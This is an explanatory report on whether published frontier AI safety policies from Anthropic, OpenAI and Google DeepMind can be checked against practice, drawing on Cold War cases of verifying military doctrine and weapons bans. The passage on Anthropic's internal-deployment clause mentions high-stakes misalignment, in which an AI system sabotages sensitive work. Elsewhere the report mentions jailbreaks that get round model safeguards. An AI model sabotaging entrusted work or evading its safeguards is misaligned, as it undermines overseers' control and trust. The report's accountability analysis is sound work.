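# Checking whether published frontier AI safety policies match what developers actually do

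## What do frontier safety policies promise, and how much of it can be checked?

A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer of highly capable AI models tests them for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The policies address risks such as models that help a novice make a biological weapon, automate attacks on critical infrastructure, or take over enough AI research to speed it up dramatically.

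The companies write these policies themselves and mostly decide for themselves whether they have followed them. Anthropic (2026) described its own as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the third version in February 2026, although laws in California and the European Union now attach duties to such documents. Outsiders also cannot see much of the conduct that the policies cover. A developer can use a model inside the company (internal deployment) well before the public hears of it, and the test results, meetings and security arrangements stay private too. An outsider who wants to know whether a policy governs what a company does therefore has to start with the published text.

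### The if-then form

Most of the policies have the same basic structure. The company names a dangerous capability and sets a capability threshold, the level of that capability at which the risk changes. It then describes the safeguards required for a model at that level. In the stronger policies, the company also commits to holding the model back if those safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas. The relevant clauses appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests frontier models and first proposed policies of this type. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy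 such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. At that level OpenAI wants safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Safeguards usually mean security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and protection against misuse, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers.

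A commitment to halt development or deployment is the most burdensome for a company and among the most often missing. METR compared twelve policies and found that all included some form of deployment safeguard, accountability measure and updating procedure. Only nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### From one policy to twelve

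METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. By August 2024, METR had three policies to compare, the third from Google DeepMind.

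The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 turned a practice of three companies into an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, each agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in the March 2025 edition of its survey and the same number in its latest full count, from December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no such framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither. Alibaba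 and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, never signed the commitments.

The number of policies has held steady, but developers keep revising them. Anthropic reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and OpenAI was working on a new version of its policy in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anyone who checks a company's conduct against its policy first has to establish which version was in force at the time.

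### Compliance and adequacy

Declared policy is what an organisation says it will do, and actual practice is what it does, including internally, where outsiders cannot see. Compliance means that practice matches the policy's wording. Whether following the policy would make the risk acceptably low is a separate question, called adequacy.

Suppose a fictional company, Harrow AI, has a policy with one rule. Before releasing a model, Harrow must give it a 100-question exam on dangerous pathogens, and if the model scores above 95, Harrow must withhold it until working filters are in place. Harrow's new model scores 91, so the company releases it without filters. But if a model scoring 80 can already talk a novice through the laboratory steps where novices usually fail, the threshold is far too high, and Harrow has done something dangerous while fully complying with its policy.

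Now suppose Harrow adopts a better rule. Before any release, an outside laboratory will test whether novices do better at harmless stand-in procedures with the model's help than without it, and Harrow will wait for the result. After a competitor announces a launch, Harrow releases its model two weeks before the trial ends. The trial then finds that the model didn't help the novices. Nobody is worse off, but Harrow has still breached an adequate policy. If the trial had found that the model did help, the model would already have been released.

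A developer may break its safety policy without causing harm, or follow the policy and still be unsafe. Checking compliance requires evidence about dates, documents and what particular people did, whereas judging whether a policy is adequate requires evidence about how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work. The field also lacks an agreed standard for adequacy. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the two questions separate. It commits the company to commissioning a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedural commitments, and it limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

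The wording of a promise affects how much we can learn by checking it. If Harrow had promised only to "consider appropriate measures where a model raises significant concerns", it could hardly break that promise, and we would learn almost nothing from a finding that it had complied.

### How much the wording pins down

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, has made the most thorough attempt to measure this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria.

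The SaferAI team based its criteria on earlier work by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapted risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking to frontier AI. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist. For one criterion, for instance, reviewers check whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of damage for cyberattacks. A policy scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't address it, 25% if the treatment is sparse, 50% if the treatment is decent but has important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the headings and another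 did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency, and the team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies would have scored 54%.

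The total scores deserve less weight than they tend to get, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark and grant that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The scores on single criteria are more useful for checking a promise because they show where the policies are weak. Companies did best at describing who decides whether to go ahead with a model and on what basis, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did badly wherever a check would need a number. None wrote a properly measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) that succeed. Most defined their capability thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful.

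Promises to halt development are similarly loose. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to stop development when safeguards fall short. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta committed to stopping only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment could lapse if a rival had an equally dangerous model. OpenAI committed to halting development at its Critical threshold, but its leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

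Stelling and colleagues conclude that commitments this vague make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised. They consider the policies more useful for internal learning than for outside accountability.

Anthropic has made a good case for loose wording, based on its own experience. In the changelog to its current policy, it explains that an early promise to run comprehensive tests every three months had pushed its teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing, and that specific methods can go out of date as research moves on. A company that commits to specific tests may therefore end up less safe than one that lets its scientists improve them. But this argument is only about whether a policy is adequate, and leaving the choice of tests to the scientists takes away outsiders' means of checking whether the company follows its policy.

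The SaferAI scores have limits of their own, and the most important is that they measure text. A company with careful practice and a thin policy scores low. One with a fine policy and poor follow-through scores high, and Stelling and colleagues say plainly that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits. Sixteen of the 65 criteria have their best score from a company outside the five at the frontier of capability. One explanation the team offers is that companies with less capable models face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises cheap. G42, for example, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits. (SaferAI helped to write G42's policy, as it discloses, so that third place calls for some caution.)

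The scores also don't measure quality. A company earns credit for setting a threshold even if, like Harrow, it sets the threshold too high, and for promising an audit even if it then picks a weak auditor. Rankings also depend on the scorecard. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also covers conduct and research output, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

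Several of the policies, including Anthropic's, have changed since SaferAI scored them, but the newer versions have drawn the same complaint. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed them in July 2026 and described them as fuller than before but still with "weak teeth", sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

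### One clause taken apart

An outsider who wants to check a single promise needs more detail than scores across twelve documents provide. It helps to take one clause and ask, as an auditor would, who decides, what triggers the duty, when it must be done, and what record it leaves.

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, for example, covers models used inside the company, including ones the public may not know about. It addresses two dangers. The first is high-stakes misalignment, in which an AI system with access to sensitive work sabotages that work. The second is automated research, in which models do the work of large teams of scientists and speed up progress accordingly. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose a significantly greater danger of either kind than any model it has already analysed publicly, it will publish an analysis of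 that model's risks within 30 days.

| Question | What Anthropic has written | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen? | Anthropic publishes an analysis of the model's risks | Outside: anyone can see whether one appears |
| Which models count? | Models in use inside the company | Inside: outsiders have no full list |
| What triggers the duty? | A determination that the risks "significantly exceed" those of models already analysed | Company's judgement: no figure defines "significantly" |
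| Who decides? | The clause has only "we"; elsewhere the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments | Outside for the job titles, inside for the decision |
| By when? | Within 30 days of the determination | Outside for the publication date, inside for the start date |
| What record is left? | The analysis itself, and a review of certain internal deployments in the next Risk Report | Outside, apart from redactions; the working papers stay inside |

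Outsiders may be unable to check whether Anthropic meets the thirty-day deadline, even though it looks like the most checkable part of the clause. The thirty days start when Anthropic makes its determination, and the clause doesn't require the company to publish that date. If Anthropic takes longer to decide, the deadline moves back without being missed.

A missing analysis is even harder to interpret. If none appears for a few months, outsiders cannot tell which of four explanations is true. Perhaps no internal model was risky enough. Perhaps one was, but Anthropic judged that it did not increase risk "significantly". Anthropic may have made the determination three weeks ago and still be preparing the analysis. Or it may have missed its deadline.

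Someone with access could sort them out quickly. A reviewer would need a list of internal models with the date each went into use, whatever memo or minutes record the determination, and the publication date to compare with that record. It would be harder to judge whether Anthropic should have reached the determination earlier, and a review confined to procedure might never address that. The policy is more specific about Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, which use nearly the same description of a riskier internal model. For those reports, Anthropic specifies that any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research falls within the description. Whether a model is deployed that way is much closer to a question of fact, though insiders would have to answer it. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously,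 with a choice of recipients.

Two statements Anthropic made in November 2026 show how much can depend on the word "determine". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes both. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report on tests and safeguards published with the model), Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for automated AI research, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, in an amended share prospectus, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's trajectory. The difference could still matter, because the policy requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model that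 the company *concludes* has crossed this threshold and the public version is significantly redacted. Whether the redactions are significant is also for the company's own officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) to judge.

OpenAI's promise about models at the High threshold is similar to Anthropic's. It applies when OpenAI itself finds that a model has reached the threshold, and it ends when the company considers the risk "sufficiently" minimised. It has no deadline because it forbids a release rather than requiring action by a date. Outsiders get the account of test results and reasoning that OpenAI promises to publish for major deployments. Google DeepMind promises them less. Stelling and colleagues found that its policy makes no commitment to publish evaluation results and refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them,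 so outsiders cannot tell from the policy who decides.

Outsiders can check some promises. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next is due by February 2027, and anyone can see whether it appears on time. Anthropic also promises to release each new version of the policy on or before the date it takes effect, with a record of the changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 to 3.4, so readers can compare the changelog with the text.

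One goal on Anthropic's safety roadmap, a published list of planned improvements, is specified more precisely than most of the company's safety policy, but Anthropic says in that policy that the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company decided in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it would test the method with a report comparing the two sets of findings. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. An outsider can see the promise, the date and the test, and has to take only the result on trust.

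Anyone can see whether a developer has delayed a model, but it is much harder to tell whether its policy required the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November 2026 so that it could strengthen safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend it if progress by January did not satisfy the company. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what it believes about its competitors: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and when every rival at that level can make a strong case that its own risks are contained. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation has arisen and will have to use its best judgement. In any other circumstances it says that it would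 "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves it free to pause or continue.

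## How have analysts judged whether a state's published military doctrine was real?

Governments had to judge one another's published promises long before AI companies wrote any. A state's military doctrine sets out when it will fight and with which weapons, and a rival can use its reading of that doctrine to decide how many missiles to build or whether to fire first in a crisis. Since 1989 some archives have opened and some of the officers who made the plans have talked about them, so in a few cases we can now compare what analysts concluded at the time with what the other side was doing.

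### Declaratory policy and action policy

Paul Nitze, who ran the US State Department's planning staff until 1953, supplied two terms for separating what a government says from what it expects to do in a January 1956 article for *Foreign Affairs*. He used "action policy" for the guidelines a government expects to follow when a contingency arises, and "declaratory policy" for statements it makes for their political and psychological effect.

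Nitze had his own government in mind. In January 1954 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would answer Soviet aggression at a time and place of its choosing, with any weapon it had. People soon called this policy "massive retaliation". The biography *America's Cold Warrior* reports that Nitze was in the audience and did not find the threat believable. Stalin had approved North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, even though the United States then held a practical monopoly on deliverable atomic bombs. Nitze compared the policy to that of a town that can't afford enough police and relies instead on being able to burn the whole place down.

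So a declaration can mislead by threatening more than a government would do, or by promising more restraint than it would show. Nitze's article also explains why governments make such declarations. He compared atomic weapons to queens on a chessboard, which may never take a piece but still determine which pawns can safely advance. If weapons can influence other states' decisions without being fired, a government's statements about them can too.

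American officials later divided nuclear policy into finer categories. The U.S. State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* (1973) separates declaratory statements from policies on employment (how the weapons would be targeted and used), deployment (where they are) and acquisition (what the country buys, and by what criteria). Outsiders can often see what weapons a state buys and where it puts them, but the employment plans that a promise about using nuclear weapons is supposed to govern are usually secret.

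### The Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first

In June 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pledged in a message to the United Nations that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. NATO kept the option of using them first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, where the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had more troops and tanks. The pledge therefore embarrassed NATO while requiring the Soviet Union to give up little. The US government dismissed it as unverifiable.

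Western analysts could compare the published doctrine with the Warsaw Pact's forces and with what they saw of its exercises. Both suggested plans for a rapid offensive, but an army that expects to be attacked may also plan to fight on enemy territory. The dispute remained largely unresolved until 1990, when West Germany took over the East German army's files.

The East Germans had destroyed many of the most sensitive papers, but about 25,000 documents survived. From these, the German Defence Ministry concluded in *Military Planning of the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe* (1992) that the Pact had prepared for a rapid attack deep into France. In the 1983 exercise Soyuz-83, its forces were to reach the French frontier by day 15 and the Spanish border by day 35. In a 1980 exercise, a Soviet, a Polish and an East German commander each had to report how he would conduct nuclear war. One front, roughly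 an army group, had about 840 tactical nuclear weapons available. Many exercises included nuclear strikes, sometimes as a response and sometimes as a surprise first strike.

The official scenarios always began with NATO aggression. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* describes an older war plan, from 1964, that began the same way. In it, the Pact quickly repulses a NATO strike and then advances as far as Lyon within nine days. The German analysts tested this premise by comparing it with what the troops then rehearsed. Planners who really expected a NATO attack would have had their units practise stopping one, but until the mid-1980s the units practised mobilising and attacking. East German staff officers also found that NATO had too few troops for the invasion their scenarios required, so they added 17 French divisions and the Spanish armed forces, although their own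 intelligence chiefs had accurate figures.

The archive has much less evidence about Brezhnev's pledge itself. The exercise papers contain no operational plans for nuclear use for some years after 1981, and then the plans reappear in 1988. The gap starts at about the time of the pledge and could be a result of it. But staffs had standing orders to destroy the papers of the Soyuz exercises, so the plans may have been destroyed too. In 1983 the Pact's commander-in-chief was also still telling officers to reckon with the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction. The German analysts found nothing on how the Soviet leadership would decide to release nuclear weapons. Former East German officials said they had learned nothing about real Soviet planning outside the exercises.

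The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington, presented a later collection of Warsaw Pact documents as evidence of a long-standing strategy that included using nuclear weapons first, though apparently to pre-empt NATO. Much of the dispute is about whether pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who seems about to strike you, counts as first use.

John Hines and colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officials who had made the military plans. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compared their answers with American estimates from the time. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published the BDM study with the interviews. The former officials said that the Soviet Union had followed a no-first-use policy since the mid-1970s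 and had never intended to start a nuclear war. They also said that pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The BDM team thought that anyone who saw a first-strike policy in the East German files had mistaken pre-emption for a first strike, because the Warsaw Pact assumed that NATO would prepare its nuclear weapons first.

By those dates, the Soviet Union had both a policy of no first use and an option to pre-empt for about five years. The officers evidently saw no contradiction, but a pre-emptive strike launched on a false alarm would have been a first use.

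Both bodies of evidence come from interested parties. Former Soviet officers had reason to present their plans as defensive, and the BDM team acknowledged that memory fades and is selective. The German study came from the defence ministry of a NATO member, and its foreword credited NATO's firmness for the collapse of communism. The two sources also conflict. The German analysts held that the Pact could not have taken the prospect of a NATO attack seriously, but nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike.

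Both accounts may be right, since a staff officer in East Berlin could know that NATO's armies were too weak to invade while a general in Moscow feared American missiles. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* supports the generals' account of their fear. East German spies obtained NATO's actual war plans, which were essentially defensive, but East German and Soviet leaders thought the plans were a cover for a coming first strike.

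That fear peaked in late 1983, 17 months after the pledge, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* describes declassified intelligence that Soviet fighter-bomber regiments each loaded nuclear bombs onto one squadron and held the aircraft at 30 minutes' notice. But the alert doesn't show whether the crews were waiting to retaliate or to pre-empt, because the aircraft would look the same in both cases.

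The records show that the Warsaw Pact trained to attack and to use nuclear weapons, and that it kept training to attack after the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. They don't show whether Soviet leaders would have kept the pledge in a crisis, because none of them had to make that decision. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

### A ban on biological weapons that nobody could inspect

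The Soviet Union's claim to obey the Biological Weapons Convention was easier to settle, because it concerned what the country was doing rather than what it might do. The convention came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three depositary governments, and bans making or stockpiling biological agents for anything but peaceful or protective purposes. But it provided for no routine inspections, and the same fermenter can grow bacteria for vaccines or for bombs.

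The main evidence before 1989 came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, American officials suspected the facility, and experts disagreed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban on biological weapons, found the meat explanation plausible through the 1980s. The US government had also weakened its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading toxins in Southeast Asia as "yellow rain". Meselson and others found that samples of the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen from bee droppings.

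In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed weapons from plague and other diseases. The Soviet government had set it up within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied everything.

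One of those hosts was Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head. He moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the programme from a far more senior position, including his own part in hiding it from the visitors. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that he had believed the Americans also had a secret programme until he toured their old facilities in December 1991 and found them derelict.

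Independent evidence later made it possible to check both men's claims. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a military origin. Meselson gained access to the city, and in 1994 he and his colleagues published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) used the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official whom the BDM team also interviewed, to show that senior Soviet officials managed the concealment. Alibek was right about the programme's existence and size, but some of his more alarming claims about what it achieved, especially about combining smallpox with other viruses, never received comparable support.

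### Iraq's declared sites

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared, most of which was at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The inspectors counted the reactor fuel and found it all there.

The inspectors' count was correct. But Iraq was running an undeclared weapons programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that they did not enter and partly at sites they did not know about. Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was trying to buy centrifuge parts, and they argued about how many years it was from a bomb. They missed its largest uranium enrichment effort, which used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the Americans had built in the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient.

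After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. A defector had described the calutrons, and that June a team outside a military base photographed trucks driving them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, inspectors found papers on the design of a bomb and spent four days in a Baghdad car park because they refused to hand them back. Iraq revealed more in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, including a crash plan begun in 1990 to turn the fuel the IAEA was counting into a weapon between inspections.

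The IAEA had verified Iraq's declaration but had not verified that Iraq had no weapons programme. In 1997 IAEA members adopted the Additional Protocol, under which countries give inspectors more information and access to more places.

Many governments then applied this lesson too broadly. When Iraq maintained after 1991 that it had destroyed its banned weapons, they assumed it was hiding them again, and the United States and Britain invaded in 2003 partly on that assumption. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

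### China's no-first-use policy

China declared on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, that it would never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. Its archives on the subject remain closed, and no one of Alibek's seniority has come forward, so analysts have judged the pledge mainly by how China equips and trains its forces.

For decades, China's nuclear forces and training fitted its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China kept a small arsenal and stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Missile crews practised sitting out an attack in sealed tunnels and firing back afterwards. A country planning to strike first would gain nothing from that training, and storing its warheads separately would delay its attack. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel made the best-known case for taking the policy seriously in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015),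 using Chinese military writings as well as evidence about the forces.

Sceptics have also cited Chinese military writings. A 2004 textbook for China's missile forces describes nuclear operations as counterattacks, but it also discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy uses conventional weapons against targets such as dams or nuclear power stations. In 2013 the government left its usual promise not to use nuclear weapons first out of a defence white paper. Some American analysts wondered whether the policy had changed. Chinese officers said it had not, and the 2015 edition restored the promise.

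China's forces have since become harder to interpret. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts. The Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 by mid-2024. The Pentagon also reported that China was building the means to launch as soon as it detected incoming missiles. One explanation is that silos are easier to target because they can't move, and China wants more of its missiles to survive an American attack. Another is that it wants new options, such as deterring the United States from defending Taiwan.

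Launching on warning can fit a no-first-use policy because the enemy has already fired, whereas the pre-emption that the Soviet officers described comes before the enemy fires. But both depend on reading a warning correctly, and a larger force on higher alert reassures outsiders less than warheads in distant storage did, even if Chinese leaders still mean the no-first-use pledge they made in 1964.

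### Team B and the habit of seeing what one expects

Analysts can also go wrong by assuming the worst. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts compete with the agency's analysts on the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The panel on Soviet objectives became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and Nitze was a member.

Team B fairly criticized the CIA's method of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But Team B concluded that the Soviet Union sought the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and it treated even missing evidence as support. When it found no sign of a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound, it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. It also predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire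 bombers by early 1984, roughly double the actual number.

The BDM interviews partly support Team B. Soviet leaders sought nuclear superiority, as the panel said and its critics sometimes forget, but the officials said they did so because they feared falling behind the United States. Burr and Savranskaya note that the interviews do not support Pipes's argument that the Soviets thought the better-prepared side could win and survive a nuclear war. A Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 had found that the country could not win such a war even if it struck first, and the General Staff concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

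American officials also came to play down the chance that the Soviet Union would strike pre-emptively, and the BDM team warned that in a crisis they might have taken a step that provoked such a strike. Although they overestimated Soviet aggressiveness, they underestimated how fear might make the Soviet Union act.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) examines which evidence people use to judge an adversary's intentions. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Theorists had predicted that observers would watch either military capabilities or actions that use up a government's resources or limit its later choices.

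She found that leaders relied heavily on their existing expectations and personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues drew conclusions from Hitler's manner and private assurances, and Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his mind about the Soviet Union. Intelligence organisations counted weapons instead. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they based their judgement of the danger on that estimate.

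Judging intentions by counting weapons can also be circular. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts projected future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred intentions from those projections. Her study shows that the leaders and the agencies in the same government could reach different conclusions because they looked at different things. It does not show which had the better method, because she deliberately does not judge who read the adversary correctly.

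### How each kind of evidence performed

The published text was poor evidence of intention in all four cases, but analysts still needed it because it determines what would count as a breach. A promise is also worth more when it binds the people who write the plans. A post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) proposed that the United States put a no-first-use policy into an executive order. A president could still override the order in an emergency, but until then planners would have to work from it.

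Forces and budgets are harder to fake than words, but they are much better evidence of what a state can do than of why it wants to do it. According to the BDM interviews, Soviet arms factories delivered more weapons than the services had asked for, and rival design bureaus built several missiles for the same job. When officials proposed cuts, the industry objected that people would lose their jobs. The weapons totals that some American analysts read as a sign of aggression therefore partly reflected an effort to protect employment. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industry had this much influence. Soviet officers made a similar mistake about American missile silos. They noticed that the silos stood close together with little protection, and concluded that such vulnerable missiles could only be meant for a first strike.

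Exercises come closer to actual plans, since soldiers can't carry out in war what they have never practised. The German analysts got their best result by comparing a scenario's stated premise with what the troops did next. But armies also rehearse actions their leaders dread. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet officers briefed the leadership on an American attack that would kill 80 million people and destroy 85% of the country's industry, then asked Brezhnev to press a launch button. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

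Insiders did best where a government was hiding something physical. Pasechnik and the Iraqi defectors told inspectors where to look, and the inspectors could then check for themselves. Insiders are less reliable on motives, and sometimes disagree even about facts. One Soviet general told the BDM team that his country had abandoned its automatic retaliatory launch system because it was too dangerous, but several of his colleagues said it had gone into service. People can also cite insiders' testimony selectively. American and British leaders used Hussein Kamel's defection as proof of how much Iraq had hidden, but left out that he had told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons.

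Actions that require a government to give something up should in principle be the most informative, because a government that doesn't mean what it says has a reason to avoid them. For decades China kept its warheads separate from its missiles, which made it harder to launch a surprise attack. Under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to let American inspectors watch. Yet Yarhi-Milo found that officials rarely agreed on which actions were credible signals. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still thought the Soviet Union was expansionist after Gorbachev made major concessions. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, continued to see the Soviets as merely opportunistic even after they invaded Afghanistan.

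## Which of those methods carry over to AI companies, and how are they applied?

An analyst who decides what an action means only after seeing it can fit almost any action to the view they already hold. Political scientists and intelligence agencies have developed several methods to guard against this, and people have used such methods outside government for decades. *Intelligence Essentials for Everyone* (1999) set out the basics of government intelligence practice for American businesses.

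A few works have since applied some of these methods to AI. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) used evolutionary game theory to study how signals from AI development push the sector towards better or worse outcomes for society. In the same year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the theory of costly signals to governments and AI developers. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and observed that the evidence most important to a decision can stay inside the company. Nobody seems to have combined these methods to test whether a company follows its own safety policy.

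### Signals, indices and costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Jack Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a signal is something an actor can easily produce whatever it intends. An index is behaviour the actor can't fake, either because faking it would take too great a sacrifice or because the behaviour is too much a part of what the actor is. A blog post about the importance of safety is a signal. If forty of a company's engineers spend their working days running dangerous-capability tests, that is closer to an index, because a company that didn't care about the results would give them other work.

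Indices can lose their value once the people being watched learn about them. If outsiders start judging companies by how many safety researchers they employ, a company can give that title to people who do other work.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) divides costly signals into two types. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that an audience at home will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying up front, for instance to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type.

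A company tries to tie its hands when it promises to halt development at a capability threshold. It sinks costs when it holds back a finished model, because it loses sales whatever happens later. But a promise ties a company's hands only if someone can detect a breach and penalize the company for it. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of an unpublished determination is weak by this standard, even if Anthropic intends to keep it, because outsiders cannot see when the 30 days start.

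Many actions cost money at once and also make it harder to back down. Slantchev, a political scientist who studies military coercion, argues that mobilising an army does both. Hiring an outside auditor is similar, because the company pays the fee and gives up staff time, and the auditor, having seen how the company works, may later contradict it.

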